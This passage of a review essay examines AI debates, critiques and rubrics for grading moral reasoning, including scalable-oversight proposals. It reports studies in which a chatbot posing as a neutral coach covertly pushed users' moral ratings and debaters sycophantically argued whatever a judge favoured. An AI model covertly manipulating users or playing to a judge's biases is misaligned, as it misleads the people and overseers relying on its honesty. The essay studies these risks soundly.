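Grading moral reasoning could be easier in one respect. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. Finding a bad step was not enough, because a solution with a bad step can still end in the right number, so the judge then had to work out the answer alone. Someone grading the reasoning in the hospital answer can stop at the bad step, without deciding whether the hospital should stay silent.

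Both that experiment and Hackenburg and colleagues' suggest limiting a critique's length. A 50-word limit would do little harm with the hospital answer, because a critic can explain the answer's error in one sentence. It could do more harm with a long argument whose fault lies in how two distant premises fit together, because the critic might have room to name the fault but not to explain it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off in mathematics and haven't yet found a less restrictive way to keep the critic from exploiting the judge.

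## AI debates about moral dilemmas

No published experiment seems to have asked people to grade ethical answers with the help of AI critiques or debates. In some of the few studies that come close, people read AI arguments about a moral question but judged the question itself, not someone's answer to it. In others, AI models debated moral questions in front of other models or just with each other. None of these studies has ground truth, so they can show that an argument changed a verdict but not that the new verdict was better.

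### Objections that people read

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, gave 130 people two trolley dilemmas: the switch dilemma, in which pulling a switch sends the trolley toward one person instead of five, and the footbridge dilemma. Participants rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice the one person on a six-point scale, read a ChatGPT argument against their judgment, and then rated it again. Their second rating was on the other side of the scale for 42 people (32%) in the switch dilemma and 48 (37%) in the footbridge dilemma.

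These arguments were much like critiques, since the researchers wanted reasoned objections rather than emotional appeals. People who had been less confident in their judgment, or had found it harder to make, were more likely to reverse it. Trust in AI made no detectable difference. Some people might have changed their answers anyway, because no group answered twice without reading an objection. ChatGPT argued against each person's initial judgment, so people who started on opposite sides read opposite arguments.

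In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the user's initial opinion determined which way a chatbot argued, whatever the merits of the case. The chatbot posed as a neutral ethics coach while discussing an immoral event that the user had rated from 1 to 9. Its hidden instructions were to push ratings below 5 up and ratings above 5 down, and to choose a direction at random for a rating of 5.

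Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, had experts grade the critiques themselves. The dataset contains 951 critiques of arguments on subjects that include normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right or wrong. In one example, someone claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and so he ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, presumably because that premise only describes what somebody believes. Another critique is that the second premise is implicitly a moral claim, because it implies that her moral beliefs are true. The same experts gave this critique scores between 0.95 and 1.

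The two critiques sound alike and both reject the argument, but only one identifies the argument's real fault. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, missed this difference and gave the bad critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. An ordinary rater might make the same mistake. Cooper and colleagues did not test whether critiques help people grade anything else.

### Debaters with a stance of their own

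Irving and colleagues' case for debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found a way to examine this assumption even when nobody knows the right answer. Liars must believe their claim is false, so experimenters who know what a debater believes can compare its sincere and insincere arguments.

The researchers began with 300 subjective questions, of which 250 were moral scenarios and 50 were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. Four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times. Each model had to take a side, and the researchers treated its most common answer as its stance. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145.

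Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a stable answer is a rough measure of what a model believes. Keeping only questions with stable answers probably also favored questions with obvious answers. The remaining questions include whether a judge should take a bribe and whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have. A model arguing against its own stance on these questions has to defend bribery or lying.

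Before choosing a side to defend, each model read a description of the judge it had to convince. The researchers wrote these descriptions to clash with the model's stance. If a model had put duty above revenge, for instance, the judge might be a vindictive person who approved of vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the side the judge supposedly favored. When they had no description of the judge, they rarely departed from their own stance.

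Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, but they had told the models to win, and appealing to the judge's prejudices is a sensible way to do that. It is still a bad sign for AI-assisted grading, because it matches Irving and Askell's earlier fear that debaters would learn to win by reinforcing a judge's bias.

The real judge was a single weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective and did not match any of the descriptions. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In simultaneous debates, both wrote each turn without seeing the other's latest argument. In sequential debates, the second speaker could answer what the first had just written and had the last word.

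The second speaker won sequential debates far more often than chance would predict in five of the six pairings of models. Carro and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the judge, but the second speaker may often have won because it had the easier case. The first speaker chose the sides and tended to take the one that suited the fictitious judge, which left the second speaker with the answer the models had preferred when asked directly. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because nobody can swap the order of speeches that reply to each other.

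### What the judge's consistency shows

All four models won more often when they defended their own stance, in both debates and consultancies. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the four models seem to have agreed on most of the questions, so a model arguing against its own stance was usually defending an answer that its opponent also found less plausible, and perhaps the judge did too. Having the debaters swap sides doesn't remove this handicap when both hold the same view. Questions that the debaters disagree on would test the claim better.

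The judge's behavior fits this interpretation. For each question, the researchers calculated how often the judge chose its more common answer across all the debates, whoever was arguing.

| Format | Judgments per question | Share that went to the more common answer | Share if the judge had flipped a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
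| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |

(The last column is a calculation from the number of judgments. It exceeds 50% because a short run of coin flips is seldom evenly split.)

The arguments, then, usually didn't decide the outcome, but when they did, the debater's skill mattered. Each model argued both sides in the simultaneous debates, and o3 won 80% of its contests with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a figure that apparently excludes ties.

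These figures also limit how accurate the judge could have been, although nobody knows the right answers. Even if its more common answer to every question were correct, the judge would have been right in only 84.5% of the simultaneous debates and 77.7% of the consultancies. Its true accuracy could be much lower, because a judge can be consistently wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a later paper by members of the same group, used factual questions and human judges instead to test whether debate makes judges more accurate.

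### Better-written arguments for the rejected side

To compare the apparent quality of arguments rather than whether they won, Carro and colleagues picked three arguments that each model had written for its own stance on a question and three against it. GPT-5-chat, an OpenAI model, compared them in pairs without being told which was which. For relevance, clarity and evidence, it more often preferred the arguments against the writing model's own stance. Those arguments also attacked the opponent more.

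So the models won more often with arguments that looked worse. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people effort and leads them to tell more elaborate stories, but they doubt how far this applies to AI. The result may simply be due to how easy the questions were. Somebody who defends taking a bribe has to supply examples and careful distinctions, while an opponent can rely on the common view that it is wrong.

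This pattern is a problem for raters who grade by quality of argument. Suppose a model, when asked directly, favors telling a patient about a drug error, and a developer has it write one case for disclosure and one for silence. If the pattern holds, the case for silence will more often look clearer and better supported, so a rater who scores those qualities will more often give it the higher grade. Yet the same model would reject that answer, and a judge who heard both sides would more often reject it too. Using those grades in RLHF would reward skill in defending positions the model doesn't hold.

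The rater may be right, because neither the model's stance nor the judge's verdict is ground truth, and a bad conclusion can have a well-written defense. But a developer can't use a quality score in place of a verdict, or assume that the winner of a debate reasoned well.

Part of the problem is that GPT-5-chat's grading criteria did not include whether an answer's reasons supported its conclusion. The hospital answer is clear and relevant, so it could score well on clarity and relevance despite its faulty step. A grading form for moral reasoning needs a separate question about whether the reasons support the conclusion. Some of the mismatch may also come from differences between the model that picked the winners and the one that rated quality. No people did either task.

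### Who speaks first

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) had the debaters give the verdicts themselves, instead of using a separate judge as Carro and colleagues did. The dilemmas came from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. From 3,272 posts, Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. The debaters, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had to blame the writer, the other party, both or neither, or say that they needed more information.

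In the simultaneous format, two models gave their verdicts and reasons at the same time. If they disagreed, each read the other's response and answered again, for up to four rounds. In the turn-taking format, the second model read the first one's verdict before giving its own.

In simultaneous debates, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 0.6% of its debates with Gemini and 3.1% of those with Claude, while Gemini changed in 41.2% and Claude in 28.2%. But GPT-4.1 seems to have been swayed by Claude's verdict when it answered second. The two models agreed on 66% of the dilemmas when neither could see the other's verdict. When Claude answered first, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time. When GPT-4.1 answered first, they agreed in that round only about 40% of the time, so reading GPT-4.1's answer seems to have made Claude less likely to agree with it.

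Sachdeva and van Nuenen separated these tendencies with a statistical model. It gives each possible verdict v a score:

score(v) = model's usual preference for v + effect of the dilemma + α × [own last verdict was v] + γ₁ × (votes for v in earlier rounds) + γ₂ × (votes for v so far this round)

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it isn't. The chance of each verdict is proportional to e raised to its score, so a model's having just given a verdict multiplies its odds of repeating that verdict by e^α. Each vote that another model has just cast for a verdict multiplies the odds of that verdict by e^γ₂.

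| Model | Effect of its own last verdict on the odds | Effect of another model's vote in the same round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | × 8.3 | × 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | × 4.4 | × 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | × 2.8 | × 5.2 |

If GPT-4.1 were equally likely to choose either of two verdicts, seeing another model's verdict before answering would raise its chance of choosing the same one from 50% to about 90%. Claude's chance would stay near 50%. After it had answered, though, GPT-4.1 tended to keep its verdict.

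The order in which the models spoke affected their verdicts as well as how quickly they agreed. When all three models took turns, with GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, they cleared the writer of blame in over 70% of the dilemmas. Moving Claude to second place removed GPT-4.1's influence. Expecting a debate could also affect a model's verdicts. Gemini cleared the writer in about 27% of cases when it judged alone, but in about 51% in the first round of a simultaneous debate, before it had read its opponent's response.

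An order effect is one of the few faults that an experimenter can identify without knowing the right answer. If the same two models reach different verdicts on the same post because they spoke in a different order, either at least one verdict is wrong or the question has no single answer and the verdicts should be less definite. If the order changes the verdict in a fifth of cases, average accuracy over the two orders can't exceed 90%, because at most one of the two verdicts in each of those cases is right.

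Instructions changed how often the models agreed. GPT-4.1 and Gemini failed to agree in 17.4% of their simultaneous debates. That share fell to 7.3% when the researchers told the models that consensus was as important as correctness, and rose to 23.9% when the models were told to focus on convincing their opponent. A rater who sees two AI systems agree about a moral question should therefore want to know which one spoke first and what instructions they were given.

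Models that began by disagreeing and later agreed also came to cite more of the same values, such as personal autonomy or empathy, which is some evidence that they agreed on more than the verdict. One model might have persuaded the other, or a model that copies a verdict might copy the reasons too. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once and used older models that do not reason at length before answering. The particular habits of GPT-4.1 and Claude may therefore not carry over to current systems, though the case for checking the order doesn't depend on those habits.

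### Copies that talk each other round

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) studied groups of two or three copies of the same model, rather than different models, which can bring different opinions to a discussion. Six models first rated alone, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. The copies then discussed each dilemma for six rounds, without assigned sides, and tried to reach a consensus. Each copy gave a private rating at the end.

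Discussion made the models more accepting of harm in "personal" dilemmas such as the footbridge case. It multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point by an estimated 1.8 (0.594 on the log-odds scale). If half the solo ratings were 4 or higher, about 64% of the group ratings would be. All six models moved in this direction, though GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Ratings of "impersonal" dilemmas, where the harm is indirect, did not change significantly.

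One printed discussion shows how such a shift can happen. In wartime, a parent must hand over one of two children to a doctor who will kill the child in an experiment, or the doctor will take both. The first copy said that the parent was acting under duress and might save one child, and rated the choice 2. The second praised this analysis, repeated the point about duress and rated the choice 3. The copies kept complimenting each other, and the ratings rose to 4 and then 5, where they stayed. The first message already contained the main reasons for leniency, and later messages added little except to call the choice an act of "moral resilience".

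A rating of 5 may be more reasonable than a 2, since many people would excuse the parent. But the copies seem to have reached it more by agreeing with each other than by finding new reasons, and the same process could lead them to a worse rating. Utilitarians would approve of the general shift and deontologists would not, so the shift alone doesn't show whether the copies' moral judgment got better or worse.

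Human groups also become more utilitarian after discussion. Keshmirian and colleagues think that the causes differ, but the AI shift is better established than any explanation of it. They write that AI groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, yet in their results for individual models, impartiality fell significantly in three of the six and did not change significantly in the others. Willingness to use harm as a means rose in five.

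An AI critic that shares the answerer's views could fail a rater in the same way. If the critic is a copy of the model that wrote the hospital answer, both may favor the same reasons, and their agreement would add little evidence beyond the first answer. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen if the copy were told to find faults.

### Judges who pick a side

People are evenly divided on some moral questions, and a rater may want help that reflects this. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models reflect such divisions when they are given different roles. The questions came from ten datasets, two of which cover moral questions. One has 43 dilemmas on which no more than 70% of people gave the same answer, and the other has 100 Reddit posts on which opinion was evenly split.

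Five models answered the questions directly and could call them debatable. They also judged pairs of short statements, one for each side, and could declare a tie. In the debates, two copies of a model argued for three rounds, then a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie. The table shows how often each model stayed neutral on the two moral datasets.

| Model | Dilemmas: answering | Dilemmas: comparing | Dilemmas: after debate | Reddit: answering | Reddit: comparing | Reddit: after debate |
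|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 3% | 1% | 79% | 26% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 39% | 30% | 73% | 11% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 1% | 5% | 22% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 3% | 53% | 45% | 1% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 14% | 19% | 99% | 27% | 26% |

In nine of the ten comparisons, models were less neutral after a debate than when they answered directly. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on the Reddit posts. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that debate doesn't preserve neutrality, but most of the drop seems to come from asking a model to choose between two texts. Judges who only compared two statements were usually just as decisive, and in six of the ten cases they were less neutral than judges who had read a debate.

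The model and the judge also answer different questions. A model that answers "debatable" is describing the moral issue, while a judge who prefers one statement may only mean that it makes the better case and may still think the issue is open. Neutrality isn't always the right response. People can be evenly divided on a question that has a correct answer, and Radharapu and colleagues accept that developers will sometimes want a model to take a side.

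They also mixed the models, so that one judged debates between others. The judge's overall rate of neutral verdicts hardly changed, whichever models were debating. They infer that a judge's stance is largely built in and that the arguments have little influence on it. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because a judge could give the same number of neutral verdicts while switching sides on many individual questions. Still, it fits with Carro and colleagues' results, in which the judge mostly gave the same answer no matter which debater argued for it.

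A definite verdict from an AI judge could mislead a rater about how contested a question is. In the hospital example, people might be evenly split on whether the patient has to be told, and a judge that declared one side the winner would hide that split.

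## What a critique of an ethical answer can be checked against

A rater who uses an AI critic to grade a moral argument has to know which of the critic's complaints they can check and which merely take a side. They have no program to run or original passage to reread, and often have only the argument itself, but that is enough to check some complaints.

### Flaws that a rater can check

The table lists five kinds of flaw that a rater can look for without first choosing a moral theory. The example arguments are invented, and each defends the hospital's silence.

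| Flaw | An argument that has it | What the rater can do |
|---|---|---|
| False factual premise | Patients never want to hear about harmless errors, so the hospital may keep quiet. | Look for evidence of what patients want. |
| Invalid step | The drug did no harm, so the patient has no reason to want to know about it. | Look for a case where the premise is true and the conclusion false, such as a patient who would rather avoid a careless ward. |
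| A word used in two senses | The patient agreed to the hospital's care, and keeping quiet is an act of care, so the patient agreed to it. | Replace "care" with "treatment" and then with "kindness", and see whether the argument survives. |
| A principle applied inconsistently | The hospital may hide the drug error to avoid upsetting the patient, but must admit a billing error that would upset them just as much. | Ask what difference between the two cases could justify this. |
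| An affected person left out | Nobody gains from disclosure, because the patient is well. | List the people affected, including the next patient on the ward, and look for them in the answer. |

A rater needs evidence from outside the answer only to check whether a premise is false. The other checks take a minute or two of thought and require judgment. Most moral arguments leave premises unstated, so almost any step looks invalid until the reader supplies the missing premise. A fair rater writes that premise down and asks whether anyone would accept it in other cases.

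Some checks also need a little moral judgment. The rater has to decide whether a drug error and a billing error differ in a way that matters, or whether the next patient's interests count. These are smaller questions than whether honesty outweighs kindness, and people who disagree about that may well agree on them.

The remaining disputes are about which value should prevail, such as whether a patient's peace of mind justifies hiding something minor from them. No critic can settle these disputes by pointing to a sentence in the answer.

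### Three critiques of the hospital answer

The hospital answer defends silence by claiming that respect for the patient means sparing them distress. One critic might name a flaw that the rater can check:

> The answer treats sparing someone distress as a way of respecting them. A comforting lie also spares people distress, but few would call it respectful. The answer gives no other reason for silence.

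The rater can confirm that the step is in the answer, that the answer contains no other reason, and that the comforting lie is a counterexample to the unstated premise. The rater can also try two meanings of "respect". If it means consideration for people's feelings, the answer amounts only to the claim that silence is kind. If it means treating patients as entitled to make decisions about their own lives, silence doesn't follow from respect and may even be disrespectful.

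A defender could correctly reply that keeping quiet isn't lying, but the answer relied on distress alone, which doesn't distinguish the two. Raters should grade the reasoning as flawed even if they think the hospital may stay silent.

Another critic might be eloquent:

> Medicine depends on trust. Every patient who goes under anesthetic trusts strangers with their life, and each small concealment weakens that trust.

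The rater can verify very little here because the critic doesn't mention any step in the answer and offers no evidence that concealment reduces trust. Concealment may well reduce trust, but even good evidence of that would be a reason against staying silent and wouldn't show a flaw in this argument for silence. The rater shouldn't change the grade because of this critique.

Since the answer is flawed, a rater who rejects it because of the passage about trust will reach the right grade. In an experiment that used only flawed answers, that would count as a success. Attaching the same critique to a sound argument for silence would expose the problem. The passage about trust applies equally well to that argument, so it would push raters to reject it wrongly. The critique about comforting lies doesn't apply, because the sound argument doesn't contain the bad step.

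A third critic might simply assert a rival value:

> Honesty matters more than comfort, so the hospital must tell the patient.

The rater can confirm that the answer never mentions honesty, but not that honesty matters more. A rater who lowers the grade because the critic says honesty matters more is trusting the critic on a question people disagree about. The grade for reasoning should again stay the same.

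If the grading form also asks whether the answer covers the main considerations, the critic could fairly write "The answer never considers honesty." The rater can check that and mark the answer down for coverage. A developer could ask critics to phrase objections this way whenever possible, but a critic could then list many trivial omissions.

### Rubrics written by philosophers

Raters could also check a critique against a written standard. The most ambitious attempt at one is *MoReBench* (2025), a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas with grading rubrics written by 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two thirds of whom have doctorates. The dilemmas range from whether to eat a friend's unappetizing meal to whether an AI agent should bend reporting rules to get medicine to sick children. Each rubric has 20 to 49 criteria, 23 on average, and was reviewed and edited by a second expert. If a critic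 claims that an answer fails a particular criterion, the rater can check the answer against that criterion.

About 39% of the 23,018 criteria cover identifying the relevant considerations, 24% cover the logic that connects them, and the rest cover clarity, helpfulness and avoiding harmful advice. A response earns credit for meeting desirable criteria and avoiding undesirable ones, in proportion to their weights, and a perfect response scores 100.

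Two experts independently judged whether responses from three AI models met the criteria for 100 of the dilemmas. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If both experts had judged 60% of the criteria met, for example, they would agree 52% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.75 would mean they actually agreed 88% of the time. That is good agreement on whether a response meets a given criterion, but the two experts might still have written quite different rubrics.

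*MoReBench* also tested whether the rubrics favor one side of a dilemma. Experts wrote strong arguments of about 500 words for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and an AI judge scored them against the rubrics. The two sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. The difference was not significant, so the test showed no sign of bias toward either conclusion, though 30 cases is a small sample.

The low scores are more worrying. The experts tried to reason well but still fell far short of full marks, probably because nobody can address 23 points in 500 words. A rubric like this largely measures coverage. According to *Notes on MoReBench*, a reader's summary, the rubrics separate bad reasoning from good but are less reliable at separating medium quality from high. A persuasive but flawed answer could easily fall in that medium-to-high range.

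Part of the difficulty comes from the weights. Based on the published distribution, the average criterion has a weight of about 2.25 (ignoring minus signs), so an average rubric has a total weight of roughly 52. Failing one "critically important" criterion, which has a weight of 3, lowers the score by about 6 points out of 100. A long answer could base its whole conclusion on the hospital answer's bad step and still, in principle, score 94.

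### Rubrics that almost every model passes

Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar think the experts' criteria are often too demanding. For *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, they had three leading models write their own rubrics, which captured 84–89% of what the philosophers' rubrics contained. When the same models answered the dilemmas, they scored only 68–72%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models know most of the relevant considerations but don't put all of them into one answer.

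The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison may be too lenient, because even Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81% of the philosophers' content. Either the main considerations in these dilemmas are easy to list, or the AI judge accepted loose matches.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* also tested the philosophers' criteria against the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of the criteria as breaking this rule and rewrote those, with a second model as reviewer. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6. The new rubrics may well be fairer to models, but a standard that nearly every answer meets does little to help a rater find flaws. It is also awkward that AI models decided which of the philosophers' demands on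 AI were excessive. Zhu and Lazar themselves want people to supervise rubrics that models write.

Model-written rubrics did have one advantage for grading reasoning, which is that more of their criteria required the reasoning to connect to the conclusion. For 100 of the dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar compared the criteria found only in the models' rubrics with those found only in the philosophers' rubrics. Across 11 models, 816 of the criteria unique to the models required this connection, compared with 102 of those unique to the philosophers.

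The hospital answer might pass even this criterion. It connects a reason to its conclusion with the word "because", but the connection is bad. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their rubrics don't test for logical fallacies or for coherence with the main argument.

### Grading one step at a time

*Beyond Ethical Alignment*, the study of models as moral assistants, comes closer to testing the connection itself. It divides a moral argument into two steps, deriving a specific rule from an abstract value and applying that rule to an action. In the hospital answer, the value is respect, the rule is to spare the patient distress, and the action is silence. Silence follows the rule, so the error is in deriving the rule from the value.

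The rater can use the study's definition of a good derivation as a test. A rule fits a value if someone displays the value by following the rule in the situation. So the rater can ask whether a hospital that hides an error to spare someone distress respects them by hiding it. Most people can answer this without a theory of respect, though some may hesitate if they think kindness and respect are the same.

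GPT-4o and a smaller model wrote the arguments. When applying a rule, they argued both that the action complied and that it didn't, which guaranteed some wrong arguments that sound plausible. Graders with at least graduate-level education marked these arguments right or wrong and rated the derivations. Experiments on AI critiques could reuse the arguments and their labels.

Models that wrote their own arguments generally did worse at deriving rules than at applying them. If AI critics have the same weakness, they will be least reliable on the kind of flaw in the hospital answer. But the size of the gap is uncertain, because an AI classifier scored those arguments and matched the human labels only 75% of the time. The study also left out models trained to reason at length.

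A critic has to notice that a person matters before pointing out that an argument ignores them. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested this ability, which they call moral sensitivity, in *Discerning What Matters*. Lay raters compared answers from six models with answers from ordinary people. On published dilemmas, which tend to highlight the morally relevant facts, no model did worse than the people on any of five tasks. On 12 new cases that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones, three of the six models did worse than the people at picking out what mattered. The researchers estimate that the weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would beat the human answer about 41% of the time.

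The researchers chose the best human answer to each case, partly for how extensive and persuasive its justifications were. This favored the human side in both experiments, so it doesn't easily explain the reversal. The models are now well out of date, and later ones may be better at this.

In the experiment with new cases, Kilov and colleagues also included answers by professional philosophers, and the lay raters did not score them significantly higher than answers by ordinary people. The philosophers may have had no advantage on everyday dilemmas, or they may have had one that the raters couldn't recognize. The agreement figures make the second explanation credible.

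| Source | Who judged | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MoReBench* | Two experts | Whether a response met a criterion | κ = 0.75 |
| *Beyond Ethical Alignment* | Graduates | Whether reasoning that applied a rule was correct | α = 0.70 |
| *Beyond Ethical Alignment* | Graduates | How convincing the derivation of a rule was | α = 0.68 |
| Kilov and colleagues | Lay raters | Which of two answers was better at a given task | 73% chose the majority's answer |

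Krippendorff's alpha (α), like kappa, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The lay raters' 73% isn't corrected for chance. With about eight raters per comparison, coin flips would put 64% of them on the majority side on average, so the 73% is equivalent to only about 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The comparison is rough because the graders, materials and measures all differed, but people agreed much more when they answered a narrow question about one criterion or step than when they chose the better of two answers. Graders should therefore agree more on a form question like "Does sparing distress show respect here?" than on how good the reasoning is. They can still agree on a wrong grade, since people with the same training may share the same mistakes.

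### Reasonable answers in place of right ones

Most tests of moral reasoning in AI compare a model's verdict with a reference answer. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers and found that 52 did this. They think this is usually a mistake, because reasonable people disagree on most complex moral questions. They argue that using the majority's view as the reference answer doesn't solve the problem, because majority opinions can contradict each other.

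Suppose three raters agree that the hospital must tell the patient if the patient has a claim to know and nothing outweighs such a claim:

| Rater | Patient has a claim to know | Nothing outweighs such a claim | Hospital must tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A developer who treated the majority opinion on each premise and on the conclusion as the correct answer would mark a valid argument wrong.

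Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable model reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only understandable mistakes. This suits the hospital answer well. Silence about a harmless error may be within the acceptable range, while the reason given for it is inadequate, and the standard lets a rater record both judgments. (Nobody can judge consistency from a single answer.)

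The acceptable range is the weak point, because deciding where it ends is also a moral judgment. Raters will agree that a hospital may not poison its patients, but they may disagree about whether hiding a harmless error is reasonable.

### A dispute about debate and philosophy

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes a detailed argument for relying on debate but excludes questions that involve value judgments, so it leaves out moral questions altogether. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, here automated research inside an AI company. Geoffrey Irving and his co-authors also assume "good human input", meaning that the human judges, or the models that imitate them, reward correct answers reliably enough.

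Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, questioned that assumption in an online discussion of the proposal. A debate may raise kinds of questions that judges have never considered, and people deal with such questions by doing philosophy, which is slow. Dai thinks people easily accept bad philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. Dai's example is academic philosophers, who disagree strongly, are each confident and rarely change their minds. Dai suggests that humanity may still make progress if left alone, but that the process is fragile and probably can't withstand strong pressure from AI systems.

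The studies of human judges support part of this. A lone AI advocate often talked people out of correct factual beliefs, and judges who were confident and wrong mostly stayed wrong even after a debate. But those studies used factual questions and single sessions. The much bigger claim that long exposure to AI arguments would damage moral thinking remains untested.

Irving broadly shared the concern but was more hopeful. He thought that if AI systems can't help people find the right philosophical theory, they might still show when a question lies beyond the limits of the theories people have. Some questions would then go unanswered. He compared this to Newton's physics, which is wrong but works across a wide range, and whose limits began to appear long before anyone had a replacement. Dai replied that, unlike with Newton's physics, nobody can say exactly where our philosophical theories stop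 working. Irving thought these problems were less likely to prove serious than Dai did, but still called the probability "not that low".

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses the plan to recognize unreliable cases. It treats a human judge as a function that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer, and it requires the whole procedure to be safe even though the judge errs. Asking more often averages out random errors but, as with panels of judges, not the errors that most people share. In the discussion, Irving proposed looking for forms of debate that report uncertainty when the questions reaching the judge differ too much from familiar ones.

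Setting cases aside is easier in grading than in many other uses of AI, because a developer can leave an answer ungraded and use the rest. But a debater who defends the hospital answer could get a real error set aside by dismissing the objection about comforting lies as a mere difference in values. A critic could do the reverse and present a preference for honesty as a point of logic.

The rater can resist both moves by asking whether the objection would still stand if they ranked the values the other way. Someone who puts comfort above honesty can still see that a lie may comfort a person without respecting them, but would reject the claim that honesty matters more. This test will fail for raters with the strongest convictions, because they can't imagine holding the other ranking.

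Another AI safety researcher in the discussion thought Dai had conflated two problems. The first was answering questions that have a true answer but take a lot of work to resolve, which occur in technical subjects as well as in philosophy. The second was answering questions that have no ground truth, where people can only deliberate, weighing their intuitions against each other until they discover what they want. The researcher put ethics in the second group and considered it a separate problem from making debate work. The researcher also sympathized with the fear that humanity could waste most of the future's value by deliberating badly.

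The distinction is useful, but it doesn't sort moral arguments as cleanly as moral questions. How to rank honesty and comfort may be a matter for deliberation alone, but whether an argument uses "respect" in two senses has an answer, which is usually easy to find. Many philosophers would also reject the claim that ethics has no ground truth. Even if the claim is right, persuasion can do harm, because a skilled AI that steers people's deliberation may lead them to a view they would not have reached, or wanted, by themselves.

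### Whether AI could find the answers itself

A more optimistic view is that future AI will be good enough at philosophy to provide the missing standard for checking critiques. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, written for the research organization Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions.

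One argument is an analogy with people. Evolution did not select anyone for philosophical insight, yet people know things they can't verify, for instance that the universe did not begin five minutes ago. If general intelligence was enough to give people such knowledge, it might be enough for AI too. The analogy is fair but limited, because its clearest examples are beliefs that hardly anyone disputes. Raters need help with disputed beliefs, and it is unclear whether people already have knowledge about those.

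The argument also assumes that people can do philosophy mostly by thought alone. A commenter on the piece at Forethought objected that progress on unverifiable questions, including moral ones, has usually come from dealing with the world. A hospital, for example, might try disclosure for a year and watch how patients respond. The results could change many people's view of disclosure, but people can see without them that the reason given in the hospital answer is inadequate.

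Bentham's Bulldog also proposes an "escalating ladder". Philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, regardless of their conclusions. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. They often can, but in Kilov and colleagues' experiment, lay raters did not score the professional philosophers' answers any higher. Errors could also accumulate: if each generation had a 90% chance of passing on a sound standard, the standard would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten generations. Bentham's Bulldog also admits that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never converge.

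Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most promising plan is Carl Shulman's. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition. The developers would then see which systems did best on questions with checkable answers, such as those in forecasting and mathematics, and trust those systems on philosophy.

This would at least test the methods before anyone relied on them. But skill may not carry over to moral reasoning. *MoReBench* found that benchmarks of mathematics, code and scientific reasoning did not predict models' scores on its moral rubrics. That is only modest evidence against the plan, because the rubrics reward coverage and the study compared models rather than ways of reasoning. The author's own doubt seems at least as serious. Good reasoning from bad moral starting points can produce consistent but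 wrong conclusions, and success at forecasting wouldn't reveal the mistake.

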